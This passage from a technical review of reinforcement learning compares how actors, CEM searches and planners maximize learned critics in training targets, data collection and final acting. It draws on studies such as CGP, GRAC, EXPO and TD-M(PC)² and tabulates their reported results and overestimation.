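The table above assumes that candidates come from the whole action range. When a generative model generates them, as in EMaQ or Q-chunking, the number of joints matters less than how often the model generates a good action. Sampling around an actor's output can't lower the critic value if the actor's own action stays among the candidates, but Jain and colleagues note that random changes in many dimensions rarely produce a much better action.

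### How far current actors fall short

Few recent studies measure the gap directly. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026) does so most thoroughly. Its actor is trained to maximize a weighted sum of past advantage estimates minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting action, rather than a plain Q-function. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual one.

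One experiment compared the actor's output in 256 states with the best action found by sampling and then running gradient steps from several starting points, at 200 points during training on Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The gap, scaled for comparison over time, rose early in training and then leveled off. The rise may have occurred because the penalty fades as training goes on. At first, the penalty keeps the best action close to the starting one, where an actor can easily find it. The penalty also smooths the objective, so the gap could be larger on a plain critic. In addition, the best action found may not be the true maximum.

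Gao, Ju and colleagues also measured how much return the actor costs. They replaced it with a solver that optimizes each action directly, using 75 steps, and trained ten seeds of each version on the four tasks:

| Maximizer | Normalized return | Training time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Trained actor | 1.18 | 626 seconds |
| Solver that uses slopes | 1.25 | 5,004 seconds |
| Solver that uses only values | 1.03 | 2,516 seconds |

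The actor's return was about 6% below the better solver's, a difference of one standard error, and the actor trained eight times faster. It also beat the other solver by about two standard errors, so a fresh search in every state doesn't necessarily maximize the Q-function better than an actor does. Both solvers improve an action step by step, as an actor's training does, so the experiment is better evidence of the return lost to amortization than of the return lost to local peaks.

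Their theory also suggests that the critic's errors matter more than the actor's gap in the long run. If the objective has a single peak and the gap stays below a fixed bound, the return lost to the gap shrinks towards zero as training continues, while the loss from errors in the advantage estimates remains. A fixed bound is a demanding assumption, however, because the unscaled objective keeps growing as it accumulates more estimates.

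*Improving Policy Exploitation in Online Reinforcement Learning with Instant Retrospect Action* (Gao, Zhao et al., 2026) makes the related argument that TD3's actor is too slow to exploit what the critic has learned. Its method, IRA, searches up to 200,000 stored actions for the ten closest to the actor's output, then pulls the actor towards the one with the highest critic value in the current state. IRA had a higher average return than TD3 on all eight tasks tested, for example 9,832 against 7,442 on HalfCheetah.

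The study doesn't measure how far either actor falls short of the critic's maximum, but it does compare the critic's values with true values. When TD3 updated its actor at every step, as IRA does, its overestimation grew throughout training, while IRA's estimates stayed close to the true values. An actor can therefore use the critic better without increasing overestimation, although IRA also restricts its actor by pulling it towards previously tried actions. IRA's gains also depend on an additional training term that helps the critic tell similar actions apart. Without that term, its return on Ant fell from 5,115 to 3,643, below TD3's 4,692.

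When an agent learns from stored data, the actor can be weaker than the critic. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) compared how different methods improve with more data. It found that performance often depended more on how the policy was trained from the critic, and on how well the policy performed in new states, than on the critic.

*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its method, QGF, trains a flow model only to imitate the data, then uses the critic's gradient to steer each refinement step when the agent acts. QGF outperformed the policy from QAM, a leading method with a trained policy, when QGF used the kind of critic that QAM normally uses. QAM's training had evidently failed to get everything useful out of that kind of critic. The study assumes that the critic is reasonably accurate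 and leaves methods that can cope with noisy critics to future work.

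## Searching in training targets, in data collection or only when acting

Arguments about search often concern different uses of the maximizer. QT-Opt's gain from new data came from searching during data collection. The worry about runaway overestimation applies to training targets, and an actor's speed matters most when a trained robot has to react in time. Separating these uses resolves some of the disagreement but not all of it, because the effect of searching in one of them depends on which actions the agent tries in another.

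Suppose the best action in some state is worth 1 and the critic values it correctly, but the critic also gives 1.7 to an action that is really worth 0.2. A thorough search picks the bad action. The consequences depend on where the designer uses the search:

- In the finished agent, it costs 0.8 at every visit to the state, for as long as the agent is in use.
- During data collection, it also costs 0.8 per visit, but the agent observes the poor result. If each attempt removes a tenth of the remaining error, the action's critic value falls below 1 after six attempts. The search then switches to the good action, after a total loss of 4.8.
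- In the training targets, it makes the state look 0.7 too valuable. At γ = 0.99, the state before it then looks 0.69 too valuable, and a state ten steps earlier 0.63.

If the search used to compute the training targets also collects the data, their inflation shrinks each time it tries the bad action and is gone after the sixth try. If an actor collects the data instead and never tries that action, the inflation can last indefinitely.

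### Search while learning, a network when acting

*Q-Learning for Continuous Actions with Cross-Entropy Guided Policies*, by Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues, presents CGP, which uses CEM to collect data and to choose a′ in the targets. The targets use TD3's clipped double estimate. Meanwhile, a network learns to imitate CEM by minimizing the squared distance between its output and the action CEM returns, but only the finished agent uses this network to choose actions.

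This makes the trained agent fast. An episode of HalfCheetah took 2.35 seconds with the network, 6.3 with two rounds of CEM and 10.1 with four. Training remained slow, at 11 seconds per episode with two rounds of CEM, compared with 5.7 for TD3.

In CGP, the network has no influence on the critic, so comparing it with CEM isolates the effect of searching when acting. The network trained to imitate CEM did slightly better than CEM almost throughout. Simmons-Edler and colleagues had expected it to reduce noise, since CEM returns a slightly different action each time and the network learns the average. They also trained a network using the critic's gradient, as in DDPG, but used it only in the finished agent. This second network did about as well when it learned alongside the critic, but was much less reliable when it learned only afterwards, from the finished critic. They suspect that a network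 trained on a fixed critic is more likely to settle on a local peak.

Averaging can produce a low-value action when the critic has two peaks of similar height. If CEM in the gripper example returned −4 half the time and 5 the other half, the network with the smallest squared error would output 0.5, where the critic value is about 0.01.

CGP came first or second on all five tasks, using settings tuned only on HalfCheetah and four runs per task. TD3 clearly won on Ant, but CGP was far ahead of it on Humanoid, although both methods train their critics in nearly the same way. CGP's lead on Humanoid is surprising because CEM should search that task's 17 action dimensions poorly. Part of the explanation may be that TD3 is more sensitive to its settings. On HalfCheetah, CGP's best runs scored lower than its competitors' best, but its scores fell less when the settings were poor. The main experiments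 don't compare critic values with actual returns, so it is unclear whether CEM increased overestimation.

Lim and colleagues also train a network with a search, but they spread the search over the whole of training. In their conditional CEM, the actor outputs a mixture of Gaussians for each state. When a state comes up in training, the algorithm draws N actions from this mixture, keeps roughly the top 20% by critic value and makes those actions more likely:

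w ← w + α Σ ∇ ln π(aᵢ|s), summed over the kept actions aᵢ,

where w stands for the actor's weights and α for the step size. Conditional CEM runs only one round each time, and the actor's weights carry the result over to similar states. In the gripper example, a mixture with one component near each object would propose actions near both. Most of the kept actions would be near the better object, so that component would gain weight.

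Here the search runs only in the actor's update, and the actor supplies the actions for data collection and for the targets. Lim and colleagues report that this did at least as well as running CEM in full at every step, with less computation. Greedy Actor-Critic, a later algorithm, trains its actor with a similar update.

They also prove that the actor keeps following CEM's average update as the critic changes, provided that the actor learns much faster than the critic and the number of samples keeps growing. TD3 instead slows the actor. The proof doesn't require the critic to be accurate, so an actor that met its conditions would follow CEM towards the critic's false peaks as readily as towards real ones.

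### One fixed critic, several maximizers

Offline learning makes it possible to finish training the critic before choosing a maximizer. Park, Frans and colleagues do this in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*. They trained critics with methods that don't involve a policy, so the maximizer couldn't affect the critic. They then derived a policy from each critic in one of three ways:

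- Weighted imitation copies the dataset's actions, giving exponentially more weight to those that the critic values above the state's average.
- A trained actor follows the critic's slope, with a penalty for departing from the data.
- Best-of-N uses 1, 16 or 64 samples from an imitation policy.

The table gives results for critics trained with IQL, which uses an expectile loss to approximate the maximum over actions in the dataset. Each score is an average over eight seeds and many combinations of dataset sizes, and the policy's settings were tuned for each combination.

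| Task | Weighted imitation | Trained actor | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, any goal | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Maze, one goal | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Kitchen | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Walker2d | 73 | 81 | 68 |
| Robot arm, from images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

In 16 comparisons, which included a second kind of critic for each task, the trained actor scored higher than best-of-N in 13 and lower in one. On the exploratory walker data, it scored almost twice as high as weighted imitation with the same critics, so a poor maximizer can fail to use much of what a critic has learned.

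Best-of-N can choose only among actions sampled from the imitation policy, whereas the actor can follow the critic's slope somewhat beyond them, so these results don't show that an actor maximizes more thoroughly than a search. The actor's lead was largest on the exploratory datasets, which contain varied but mostly poor actions. A policy that imitates such data well rarely produces a good action, but the data are varied enough to make the critic's slope informative.

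Park and colleagues then tested two ways to improve a finished policy while it acts. The first, OPEX, moves each action one step up the slope of the fixed critic:

a ← a + β ∇Q(s, a).

The second, called test-time training, continues to update the actor on the states it meets, with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Both methods leave the critic unchanged. On eight tasks with eight seeds each, they outperformed both the original policy and best-of-16 in many cases, often by a wide margin.

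A step up the critic's slope can correct a policy's action in unfamiliar states, even though the policy has already learned from the same critic, provided that the critic generalizes to new states better than the policy does. In a separate experiment, offline agents continued learning from new experience. On many tasks, their actions moved closer to those of a near-optimal expert in states the agents visited themselves, but not in states from the dataset, even ones held out of training. The policies had apparently already learned what they could about familiar states and did worse in unfamiliar ones.

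The gains should be read with caution for two reasons. First, the original policy came from weighted imitation, which usually made poorer use of the critic than a trained actor did, so OPEX may have recovered value that a better actor would already have found. Second, Park and colleagues set the step size β separately for each task, from 0.0003 in the kitchen to 1 on the exploratory datasets. Part of this range may come from differences in the scale of the critic's values, but a designer who doesn't know the right step size needs test episodes to find it, and too large a step could move the action somewhere the critic is wrong.

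### Searching in the targets

*GRAC* (Shao, You and colleagues, 2020) starts CEM from the actor's output rather than the middle of the action range. The search draws 256 actions from the actor's Gaussian, keeps the best five, fits a new Gaussian to them and draws once more. GRAC uses this search to collect data, compute targets and pull the actor towards better actions. The trained agent takes the actor's average action without searching.

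The target combines two actions. The actor, which learns mainly from the first critic's slope, proposes a₁. CEM searches nearby for an action a₂ that the second critic values highly. The target is then

y = r + γ max(m(a₁), m(a₂)), where m(a) is the smaller of the two critics' values for a.

Suppose the critics give a₁ values of 12 and 8, and a₂ values of 9 and 10. The ordinary clipped double estimate would use 8, the smaller value for a₁. GRAC takes the smaller value for each action and uses the larger of the two, which is 9. Its target is therefore never lower than the clipped one for the same critics. The search strengthens the maximization, but it raises the target only when both critics' values for a₂ exceed the clipped estimate.

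GRAC matched the best earlier method on Ant and outperformed all of them on five other simulated robots. When Shao and colleagues replaced GRAC's target with the ordinary clipped estimate on Ant, the first critic's values rose far above the second's and performance collapsed. Removing a search from the targets therefore made learning less stable, which is the opposite of what we would expect if stronger maximization were the main danger.

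But removing CEM changed more than the strength of the maximizer. Every target action then came from an actor that favors the first critic, so nothing balanced the two critics. GRAC also might be unusually easy to destabilize, because it replaces lagged copies of the critics with a penalty for changing the values in the next state. Shao and colleagues tried another remedy, training the actor on the smaller of the two critics' values. With four seeds each, this did slightly better than full GRAC on Hopper and Walker2d and worse on HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. They compared the critics with each other but not with actual returns, so the collapse is evidence of instability, but the amount of overestimation is unknown.

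Dong and colleagues tested this more directly with EXPO, which normally picks the best of 16 actions, eight from its imitation model and eight adjusted versions of those, both when acting and when computing targets. When they kept the search for acting but computed the targets from a single action, success rates fell substantially on two robot-arm tasks, moving a can to a bin and fitting a tool onto a square peg. Their explanation is that the critic then estimates the value of the imitation model's typical action rather than the best one available, which slows learning.

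The experiment compares strong maximization with almost none, and doesn't include an ordinary actor, which would be somewhere in between. If critic values were normally distributed and the candidates independent, the best of 16 would be on average 1.77 standard deviations above a single draw. The experiment also covers only two tasks, and standard runs in the study used three seeds. Oren and colleagues' experiment with TD3 is better evidence about the effect of stronger maximization, since returns rose when a copy of the actor, used only for the targets, was given extra gradient steps.

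The later paper *OGPO* (2026) describes EXPO+, a variant of EXPO that changes how the large model learns by imitation but not where the search is used.

### When a planner acts and an actor supplies the targets

If errors in the targets are the most harmful, an obvious compromise is to search when acting and use a weaker maximizer in the targets. TD-MPC2, a widely used algorithm, works this way. It learns a model that predicts the next state and reward, and a planner uses the model to compare short sequences of actions. With a horizon of three steps, a sequence's score is

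r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃),

where the r's are predicted rewards and V(s₃) is the critic's value for the actor's action in the last predicted state. The planner samples 512 sequences per round for six rounds, refitting a Gaussian around the best 64, much as CEM does. The agent executes only the first action and then plans again. The targets use an ordinary actor trained on the critic.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, found that this arrangement can cause severe overestimation. They compared the critic's values in starting states with the returns the actor obtained over 100 episodes, using three seeds per task:

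| Task | Action dimensions | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Four-legged dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, slide | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

On the last task, the critic's values were more than 20 times the actual returns. Those returns come from running the actor, so the planner's better performance can't explain the excess.

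Lin and colleagues blame the mismatch between the planner and the actor. The data contain the planner's actions, but the targets use the actor's. If the critic overvalues an action that only the actor would take, the agent rarely tries it and the error persists, much as it would with a fixed dataset. They illustrate this with a small world that has two final states, one of which the critic overvalues. A planner that uses the real rewards one step ahead goes to the other final state and collects a reward of 10, so the critic's error is never corrected. When the planner later starts from the other side, where it depends on the critic's value, the same error leads it to the worse final state. An agent that followed the critic alone would have visited the overvalued state early and corrected its value.

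Their remedy leaves the planner alone and adds a term to the actor's objective:

Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s).

The first two terms are SAC's objective, and μ is the planner's distribution over actions, so the last term rewards the actor for choosing actions the planner would choose. This objective greatly reduced overestimation on all four tasks and more than doubled average return on 14 tasks with the 61-dimensional humanoid. The average gain across seven less demanding tasks was slight, with clear improvements for the dog and little change for a simpler humanoid.

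The experiment leaves two explanations open, because keeping the actor close to the planner both reduces the mismatch and makes the actor a weaker maximizer of the critic. In a test on two tasks, an actor trained only to imitate the planner, not to maximize the critic, did nearly as well as the full method, which fits either explanation. Using the planner's own action in the targets would help separate the two explanations, because it would remove the mismatch without weakening the maximization, but Lin and colleagues didn't try this.

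Their result is also hard to reconcile with EXPO's. Computing targets from an imitating network worked well with TD-MPC2's planner and badly with EXPO's search. One possible reason is that EXPO's imitation model also learns from demonstrations, so its typical action may be much worse than the one the search would choose. The planner also adds three steps of predicted reward before it relies on the critic, so it can improve on the actor even if the critic only estimates the value of the actor's ordinary behavior.

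### Comparing the three uses

| Method | Training targets | Data collection | Finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt | CEM | mostly CEM | CEM |
| CAQL with exact search | exact search | small actor | small actor |
| CGP | CEM | CEM | network imitating CEM |
| GRAC | actor or nearby CEM | actor or nearby CEM | actor |
| EXPO | best of 16 | best of 16 | best of 16 |
| TD-MPC2 | actor | planner | planner |
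| TD-M(PC)² | actor close to planner | planner | planner |

In two of these methods, CAQL and TD-MPC2, the actions in the targets can differ systematically from the actions the agent tries. These two also have the clearest trouble on large robots, although CAQL searches in the targets and TD-MPC2 searches everywhere except in the targets. The methods differ in too many other ways for this to be proof, but it suggests that a designer should worry less about whether the targets contain a search and more about whether the agent tests the actions the search picks.

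Searching in the finished agent is the easiest use to study, because a designer can change the maximizer without retraining the critic. A search or a few gradient steps help when the actor chooses actions that the critic rates well below its maximum, as happened with weighted imitation and with SAVO after Jain and colleagues removed its extra actors. A network that had learned well from the same critic usually matched or beat a fresh search. Trying a search is reasonably safe in simulation, where the designer can measure the returns and turn the search off, but on a physical robot each overvalued action can do real harm.

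For training targets, the evidence favors a moderate search close to actions the agent tries. EXPO's test and the extra gradient steps in TD3 support this, and GRAC's results are compatible with it. Searching the whole action range in the targets is harder to defend when a different maximizer collects the data or when the data are fixed. CGP searched the whole range in its targets successfully, but it also used the same search to collect data and computed the targets with a clipped double estimate.

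The argument for a strong search is best for data collection, because the agent tests whatever the search finds and so tends to correct mistakes. But this use also has the least direct evidence. None of the experiments above changed the maximizer during data collection while keeping the other two uses fixed. QT-Opt's improvement came with additional training as well as new data, and TD-MPC2's planner collected good data even while the critic's values for the actor became extremely inaccurate.

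A full comparison of one search with one actor would cover eight combinations, with two choices each for training targets, data collection and final acting. It would need only four training runs per seed, because the maximizer used for final acting can be swapped after training. In each run, the experimenter would also have to compare the critic's values with actual returns, separately for the actions in the targets and the actions the agent tried.
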